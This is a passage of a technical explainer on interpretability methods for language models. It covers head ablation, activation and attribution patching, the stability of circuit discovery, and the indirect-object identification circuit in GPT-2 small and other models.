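The drops from removing each head alone add up to only 1.0, so testing one head at a time would badly underestimate the pair's combined effect. When heads work in series, adding their separate effects overestimates the combined effect. With no self-repair, removing the steering head causes a drop of 2.5 and zeroing the invented head causes a drop of 2.6, but removing both causes a drop of only 2.6.

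Real heads can behave like the backup pair. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested two groups of heads on IOI in Pythia 1B. Mean-ablating five heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while mean-ablating five that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and reduced the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Ablating the first group therefore lowered accuracy only when the second group was also ablated.

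Ablating heads only as a group can also hide opposite effects and lead researchers to count a harmful head as part of the mechanism. When Xu ablated five heads together in another model, OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 26.6 points on prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. Ablating each head alone lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, made almost no difference for one, and raised accuracy by 13 points for the other.

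MLP layers can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. With groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the largest joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the answer

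Zhang and Nanda also tested how the choice of corruption affects a search for IOI heads in GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time on 500 prompts and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the name. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they found all three with almost every version of the test.

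Their explanation is that each corruption traces different information. Changing the second name alters which of the two names is correct, but both still appear earlier in the sentence. Replacing the earlier names changes which names the model can copy. If researchers corrupt one template in the first way and another in the second, they may find different heads even when the model uses the same heads for both.

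Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a word's embedding, which may break the mechanism as well as remove the information. On clean prompts, the three name-copying heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although it helps on clean prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

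### What each metric misses

The choice of metric can also cause a head to be missed. Head 11.10 pushes against the correct name, so restoring its output should make that name less likely. But after the name swap, the correct name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most that much. It fell by 0.022, which was too little for Zhang and Nanda to flag the head, but they did flag it when they used the logit difference as the metric.

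Probabilities also exaggerate some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but warn that general damage to the model can also increase it. A corrupted model often gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one, so any change that makes its predictions less confident can look like a recovery. Checking each name's logit separately should reveal this.

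Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit, so it doesn't change when an ablation only shrinks that token's lead. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 above the logit for "John" and an ablation reduces the gap by 2.2, "Mary" still leads by 1.3. Xu ablated five heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP parameters. The average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

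Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the two names. The intact OLMoE model scored the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but ranked it first overall on only 58.6%, because function words and punctuation often scored higher. An ablation that lowered only the scores of those other tokens would improve accuracy without affecting the choice between names. Reporting both measures shows when this happens.

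### Why one circuit gets many scores

The same choices affect a circuit's faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%.

Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at only some. The score rose with the number of sentences averaged.

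Even with the method held constant, the circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. On a few prompts, it scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% can therefore combine scores far below 100% with scores far above it.

No single ablation is correct for every purpose, as a hand-built model illustrates. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections supplies only each character's position. This connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. It appears unnecessary under resample ablation, because positions are the same in every input and the information is left intact. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for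 one that only chooses between the names.

### Would any other heads have done the same?

Ablating several heads is likely to damage a model whichever heads they are, so a matched-random control ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads, usually from the same layers. Xu repeated this control ten times for each of several comparisons. In Pythia 1B, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 69 points on a task that asks for a later year than the one given. Ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect, so the selected heads mattered.

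The control was much less reassuring on a task that continues sequences such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, ablating the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points. All five were in layer 0, and ablating random sets of five other heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. An earlier test with a single random set had given a loss of only 40.7 points, so relying on it would have overstated how much the selected heads differed from the others. Xu concludes that this control is weak in layer 0, where heads do basic processing that almost any task needs.

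The ratio between the effects of ablating selected and random heads is also unstable when the random effect is close to zero. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating five name-attending heads lowered IOI accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads, which Xu reports as a 34-fold difference. The random sets had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the 18-point drop is about 3.4 standard deviations from their average. This is still strong evidence, and standard deviations are easier to compare with other results.

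Li and Subramani also match the type of component, so that a circuit with ten heads and three MLP blocks has a control with the same mix. They measure a circuit's importance as:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% after the random ablation and 25% after the circuit ablation, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 25)/90, or 0.5. Across six tasks and five models, most circuits of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity.

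A circuit can beat a random control without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani also ablated circuits from other tasks. With one of their two circuit-finding methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did on average. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of the circuits that the first method found in two Gemma 2 models. The 0.7-point gap is therefore only weak evidence that attention heads are equally interchangeable between tasks.

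## Can gradients rank every head at once, and do the rankings agree?

Every patching test needs its own run of the model, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections, or edges, in the model, and patching each of them on the same prompts would take over 32 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from three passes through the model per prompt.

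### Replacing the patch with a slope

Suppose that a head outputs the vector a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and that M is the logit difference. Patching measures M(a′) − M(a). The gradient ∂M/∂a lists how fast M changes as each entry of a changes. If M changed at a constant rate, multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation would give the exact effect. In general, it gives a first-order approximation:

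M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Running the model once on each prompt gives both activations for every component, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. For the edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. Hanna and colleagues credit the technique to Neel Nanda.

Unlike direct logit attribution, the gradient includes every path from a head to the output, including paths through MLP blocks and through the attention of later heads. It can therefore assign importance to a head that affects the output only by influencing another head.

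### When the slope misleads

The approximation fails when the slope at the clean activation differs from the slope between the corrupted and clean activations. For example, M(a) = min(a, 1) rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, the true effect is 1. The slope is 1 at a = 0, which predicts an effect of 2, and 0 at a = 2, which predicts no effect. The average slope between the two points is 0.5, which predicts the correct effect of 1.

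Attention weights flatten out in a similar way. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two words, and an earlier head raises the weight on the right one from 0.5 to 0.99. The slope of a two-word softmax at weight p is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at 0.99. Attribution patching would therefore estimate the change in weight as 0.05, when it was really 0.49. So the method may miss a steering head because the head's effect on the weight is so strong.

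The choice of metric can cause the same problem. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. In the unpatched run it is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, a method first used to score input words, averages the gradient along the path between two inputs instead of using the gradient at one end. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. No real text has these blended embeddings, but the model can still process them. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes up to five times as long as EAP.

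They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and sometimes far more so. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, because EAP had scored the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low. But on IOI, with logit difference as the metric, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

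EAP-IG's scores correlated with those from exact patching at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which Hanna and colleagues consider more important because most edges hardly matter for a given task.

### Weighting each step by how far the activation moves

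Blending the inputs evenly doesn't make a head's output change evenly. It may change quickly at first and then slowly, but EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes conductance instead, which weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. Divide the path into n steps, and write aₖ for the activation and gₖ for the gradient at the start of step k, counting from 0:

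integrated gradients = (aₙ − a₀)/n × Σₖ gₖ

conductance = Σₖ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

For a vector, both formulas apply to each entry and the results are added up. To see the difference, let M(a) = min(a, 1) again, but suppose that a reaches 1 after the first of four steps and needs the other three to reach 2:

| Step | Activation moves | Slope at start | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
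| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.33 to 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.67 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 1 |

The true effect is still 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 because the slope was steep for only a quarter of the steps, even though the activation covered half its distance in those steps.

Suppose the output is a sum of separate branches, each depending on its own activation. A good score should be larger in absolute value for branches that change the output more when patched. The paper proves that conductance always has this property, unlike integrated gradients, because a branch's conductance equals the change that patching it causes.

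The counterexample has two branches with true effects of 2/3 and 1. The first activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. Its average slope is 2/3 and its total movement is 5/3, so integrated gradients gives it 10/9. The second branch has a constant slope and gets the correct score of 1, so the weaker branch ranks first. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

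In a real model, later components combine what earlier ones write, so the model isn't a sum of separate branches. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that conductance ranks real heads correctly. The paper argues that the property is a minimum requirement, partly because the residual stream is a sum.

The resulting method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits in practice. The researchers tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on subject-verb agreement, IOI and the task of naming a later year. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit for each set. They did this one template at a time because they had found that different templates activate different circuits. The Jaccard index between the four circuits was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same.

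Stability alone would be a poor goal, since a method that always returned the same edges would score perfectly. CEAP's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, but they were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. According to the paper, this is because ablating the edges outside a circuit moves the remaining activations off the path that determined their scores. Both methods used 200 steps in these tests, far more than the five Hanna and colleagues recommend.

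### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) takes as much compute as attribution patching but uses a modified gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the modifications from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. The backward pass treats the scale in every normalisation as a constant. For the non-linear function in an MLP block, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

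For min(a, 1) at a = 2, the ratio of output to input is 1/2. If the corrupted activation is 0, the activation changes by 2 and the estimated effect is 1, which is correct. If the corrupted activation is 1, the activation changes by 1 and the estimate is 0.5, but the true effect is 0.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. These are the correlations for four of them:

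| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP improved on plain attribution patching mostly in MLP blocks. For attention outputs, attribution patching already reached at least 0.879 in six of the eight models, and it was slightly better than RelP in GPT-2 small. Neither method did well in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A gradient method that takes little compute can therefore be quite accurate for attention on IOI, but its accuracy in one model is weak evidence of its accuracy in another.

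### Two methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani ran two circuit-finding methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same prompts in models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored every head and MLP block on 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

The two methods' scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means the same order. Their circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped much more, at 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The scores agreed most in the two Llama models, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.61 depending on the task, but the circuits in those models still overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

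Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods rank heads against MLP blocks. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, heads made up 5% of the EAP-IG circuit and 81% of the RelP circuit. Two circuits of equal size with those proportions could share at most 24% of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.14), even if both methods ranked the heads identically. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that their rankings of the heads differ as much. But because its circuit contains so few heads, EAP-IG is a poor way to find them in this model.

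Li and Subramani's version of RelP also holds attention weights constant in the backward pass, unlike the original experiments. A head that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend therefore scores zero, however important it is. EAP-IG can still give it a nonzero score.

EAP-IG's results also differ from those of ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by actually patching them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two in five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The Jaccard index between their edges ranged from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest. When EAP-IG's circuits had as many edges as ACDC's, they kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed substantially more edges to do comparably well, so a short list of its top edges can leave out much of what the model needs.

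Mid-range overlap scores are hard to interpret. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for completing phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category. The circuits' components had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

### Repeating one method on new data

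Even a single method can give different circuits each time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first used exact patching in GPT-2 small, to separate real variation between prompts from errors in EAP's approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

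Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 5% of the mean. An error this small wouldn't move a very strong edge far down the list, but it could easily swap two edges with nearly equal scores, which would change the circuit if the cutoff falls between them.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the prompts and searched for circuits again with EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the same three tasks as the CEAP tests. In one test, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. In the others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The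 results for IOI show how much this depended on the model:

| Change to the IOI prompts | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| New dataset | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be somewhat more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. But bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, so such a large gap suggests that the tests also differed in some other way. The quality of the circuits is further evidence of this. In Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement. These figures are therefore weak evidence that circuits are robust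 to rewording.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the gradient method, the way of combining scores and the replacement activations. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on the later-year task.

These circuits were tiny, though. The 0.071 comes from circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge, and the 0.086 from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. These settings can produce very different small circuits, but this is weaker evidence that a larger, faithful circuit would change as much.

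Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this threshold, with an index of 1.00.

### Reading a head's rank

The top of a ranking can be much more reliable than the rest. Méloux and colleagues also collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and most of those appeared in fewer than 30% of the circuits. But the edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84%, and the edge from head 8.3 to the query of head 9.9 in 80%. A Jaccard index gives these edges the same weight as those that come and go near the cutoff, so it can understate how stable the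 main parts of a circuit are.

A high rank is a good reason to test a head by patching or ablation. But the rank only estimates the head's effect on one metric, for one set of prompts and one kind of corruption, and it doesn't show what information the head moves. Many of these rankings also ignore the sign of the score, so a head near the top may make the correct answer less likely.

A low rank is weaker evidence that a head doesn't matter. The gradient may be near zero, or MLP blocks may fill the available places in the ranking. Even exact patching would give a low score to a backup head.

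To compare rankings between two templates, researchers also need to know how much the ranking changes within one template. If two batches of prompts from the same template give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.4, then an index of 0.4 between templates is no evidence that the model uses different heads for them.

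## Which heads supply the name in the indirect-object task?

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues tried to find out what each important head does, as well as which heads matter. They describe a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, and claim that it carries out a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
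3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

These steps don't use the rest of the sentence, so the algorithm should work in almost any sentence that repeats one of two names. If both names repeat, no name is left after step 2 and the algorithm gives no answer. Researchers can check both predictions by changing the prompt.

### From the repeated name to the answer

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first step happens at the second "John", where two kinds of head detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads instead attend to "went", the word after the first "John", using a record that previous-token heads have left there that the preceding word was "John". Induction heads usually help a model predict the word that followed last time, but here their output marks "John" as a repeat and shows where it first occurred.

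At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name movers. Name movers copy the earlier names they attend to. The S-inhibition signal reduces their attention to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

| Class | Heads | Where they read | Circuit's logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|---|
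| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | 4.07 |
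| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from "to" to various names | not given |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside the circuit plus one class of heads inside it. The complete circuit scores 3.10 in their main text but 2.62 in the appendix these figures come from, so only the large differences mean much. Without the S-inhibition heads, the circuit barely prefers "Mary" to "John".

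### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the heads. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

The three helpful heads gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The more attention they gave to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). This suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. But on ordinary IOI prompts they mostly attend to the correct name, so the researchers needed a test that didn't depend on attention.

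"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether heads copy the names they attend to. It took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix, which gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name. It then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The test covers only names, so it doesn't show whether these heads would also copy a city or a number.

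Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers' attention. The name movers' values seemed only to carry the name, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key can't contain much about the task. So the researchers patched paths into the queries at "to" and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

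The S-inhibition heads could be steering attention away from the word "John" or away from the place where "John" first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same names but with "Mary" and the first "John" swapped, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Across six such combinations, a simple sum fitted the results to within about 7% of the original logit difference:

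logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the signal points to the right place and −1 if it points to the wrong one. Name is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than a fixed place in the sentence. Signals from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance worked just as well (3.57, compared with 3.56).

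S-inhibition heads don't attend much to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching paths into their values identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Changing only the position information in these heads' outputs reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. The previous-token heads were found last, through their effect on the induction heads' keys at "went". The circuit also includes three heads with less clear attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

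Most of these early heads show the same attention patterns on text unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any others, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three duplicate-token heads. Head 0.10 didn't show the pattern. These results are good evidence that the attention patterns don't depend on the IOI templates, although the researchers left out some checks on what the duplicate-token heads write.

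### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that stand in

Negative name movers attend to names much as name movers do, but lower the logit of whichever token they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output-value matrix and repeated the copying test, these two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculate that the heads make the model's predictions less confident because a confident wrong answer greatly increases the training loss.

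Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads had increased their direct contributions. The backup name movers are the eight of these with the largest effects that weren't already in another class. One of the two negative name movers now reduced the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, slightly increased it.

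The backup heads all help when the name movers are missing, but they behave differently on intact runs. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Inside the circuit, removing the three name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.11, and removing six of the backup heads as well lowers it to 0.81.

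### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the full model's. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit half the size, with 13 heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model. It left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three heads with unclear patterns. A close match doesn't show that a circuit is the right one, because leaving out heads that oppose the answer can make up for leaving out heads that support it.

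Completeness is a harder test, which removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether their logit differences stay close. Those of the 26-head circuit and the model did stay close when the set was random or consisted of a whole class. The 13-head circuit failed even these milder tests, because the full model could still use its backup heads. Wang and colleagues then searched for the sets that would produce the widest gap, and found a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the sets contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three different classes. The researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing in such cases.

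The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for other heads to remove first, so that removing this one would then change the logit difference. Removing each head changed it by at least 1% of the model's original value, but that is a low threshold, and some heads barely exceeded it.

All these tests leave the MLP blocks running normally. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together brought the full model's logit difference down to −1.1. So the 26 heads can't do the task without the MLP blocks, and the account doesn't cover what those blocks contribute.

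Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations along every path that an explanation treats as irrelevant, rather than replacing whole heads. He allowed many paths from the embeddings into the circuit, but kept only direct connections between the heads inside it. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. The three-step algorithm therefore summarises the main route through the model well, but probably doesn't cover everything the model does on these prompts.

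### The same kinds of head in smaller and larger models

The task doesn't require 26 heads. Adhikari (2025) trained small attention-only models from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI, and a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly. Other language models could therefore solve the task quite differently. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the logits, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name.

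The best evidence that the head classes recur comes from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. They confirmed the head types by path patching and scored each head by how strongly it performed a function such as copying names. Name movers appeared in models of all sizes after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

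Copy-suppression heads, which include GPT-2 small's negative name movers, worked differently across models. These heads lower the logit of a word that already appears in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, that word is "Mary", the correct answer. Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models the heads mainly lower the logit of "John", which occurs more often, and so help the model.

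These circuits come from only 70 prompts, and the corrupted version of each prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". Zhang and Nanda found that this corruption picks out only one of GPT-2 small's three name movers, so the search may have missed some in Pythia too. Lists of individual heads in Pythia-160M do differ. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which follows Tigges and colleagues, gives 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 as S-inhibition heads and 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 as name movers. *Talking Heads* (2024) used path patching on the same model and found 6.6 feeding a name mover, but that name mover was 9.5, which isn't on the other list. (Head 10.7 is a name mover here and a negative name mover in GPT-2 small, but head numbers have no meaning across models.)

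### Why one "GPT-2" failed the task

Xu reached a less reassuring conclusion from models with about a billion active parameters. Xu chose this size because a smaller model, labelled "GPT-2 124M", could barely solve IOI. It ranked the correct name first on 13% of prompts and above the wrong name on 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3% on the second measure for GPT-2 small, which also has 124 million parameters.

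The scoring doesn't explain the gap, because the 57% and the 99.3% both count how often the correct name scored higher than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the correct name ranked first. The prompts don't explain the gap either, because they were similar in both studies. Xu used a single frame in which two people go to a place and one gives the other an object, which is nearly the same as one of the 15 templates in the original study. Both studies used the two name orders.

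The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model with GPT-2's design that was trained separately on FineWeb, a web-text dataset. Xu doesn't specify which weights the IOI test used. If the test used the FineWeb-trained weights, the result wouldn't conflict with the original study, and would show that a model with the same design and size can fail to learn the task.

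### Four screens in three models

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, all of which gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of 500 prompts. A screen picked out each type of head by where it attends:

- Previous-token heads attend to the preceding token at least 100 times as much as to an average other token, and more selectively than to any other standard target.
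- Induction heads attend at least 50 times as much as average to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.
- Name-mover candidates are the five heads with the highest ratio of attention to the correct name over attention to the repeated name, measured at the end of the prompt.
- S-inhibition candidates attend at least twice as much to the repeated name as to the correct one. Xu took the five that attend to it most.

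Xu then mean-ablated each group and measured how many percentage points the accuracy changed. Where Xu reports ten matched-random controls, the table gives their average and standard deviation in brackets:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
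| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Previous-token heads have the largest effect in Pythia, S-inhibition candidates in OLMo, and name-mover candidates in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers should search for the circuit separately in each model.

The drop of 82 points in Pythia is by far the largest, but it comes from removing eight heads rather than five, and Xu doesn't report ten random controls for it. Random controls can vary a lot in Pythia 1B; in the companion paper's induction test, accuracy after removing random sets of heads ranged from 0.65% to 36%. However, ablating the same eight previous-token heads had no effect on Pythia's accuracy at naming a later year, so the model doesn't need them for every task.

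The gains are harder to interpret. Removing Pythia's name-mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 points, only about one standard deviation above the average change from removing random heads. This shows that the model can do the task without these heads, but is weak evidence that they do harm. OLMoE's 26-point gain may have little to do with choosing between the names, because its main errors on this measure come from ranking function words and punctuation above both names.

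### Does a different main type mean a different mechanism?

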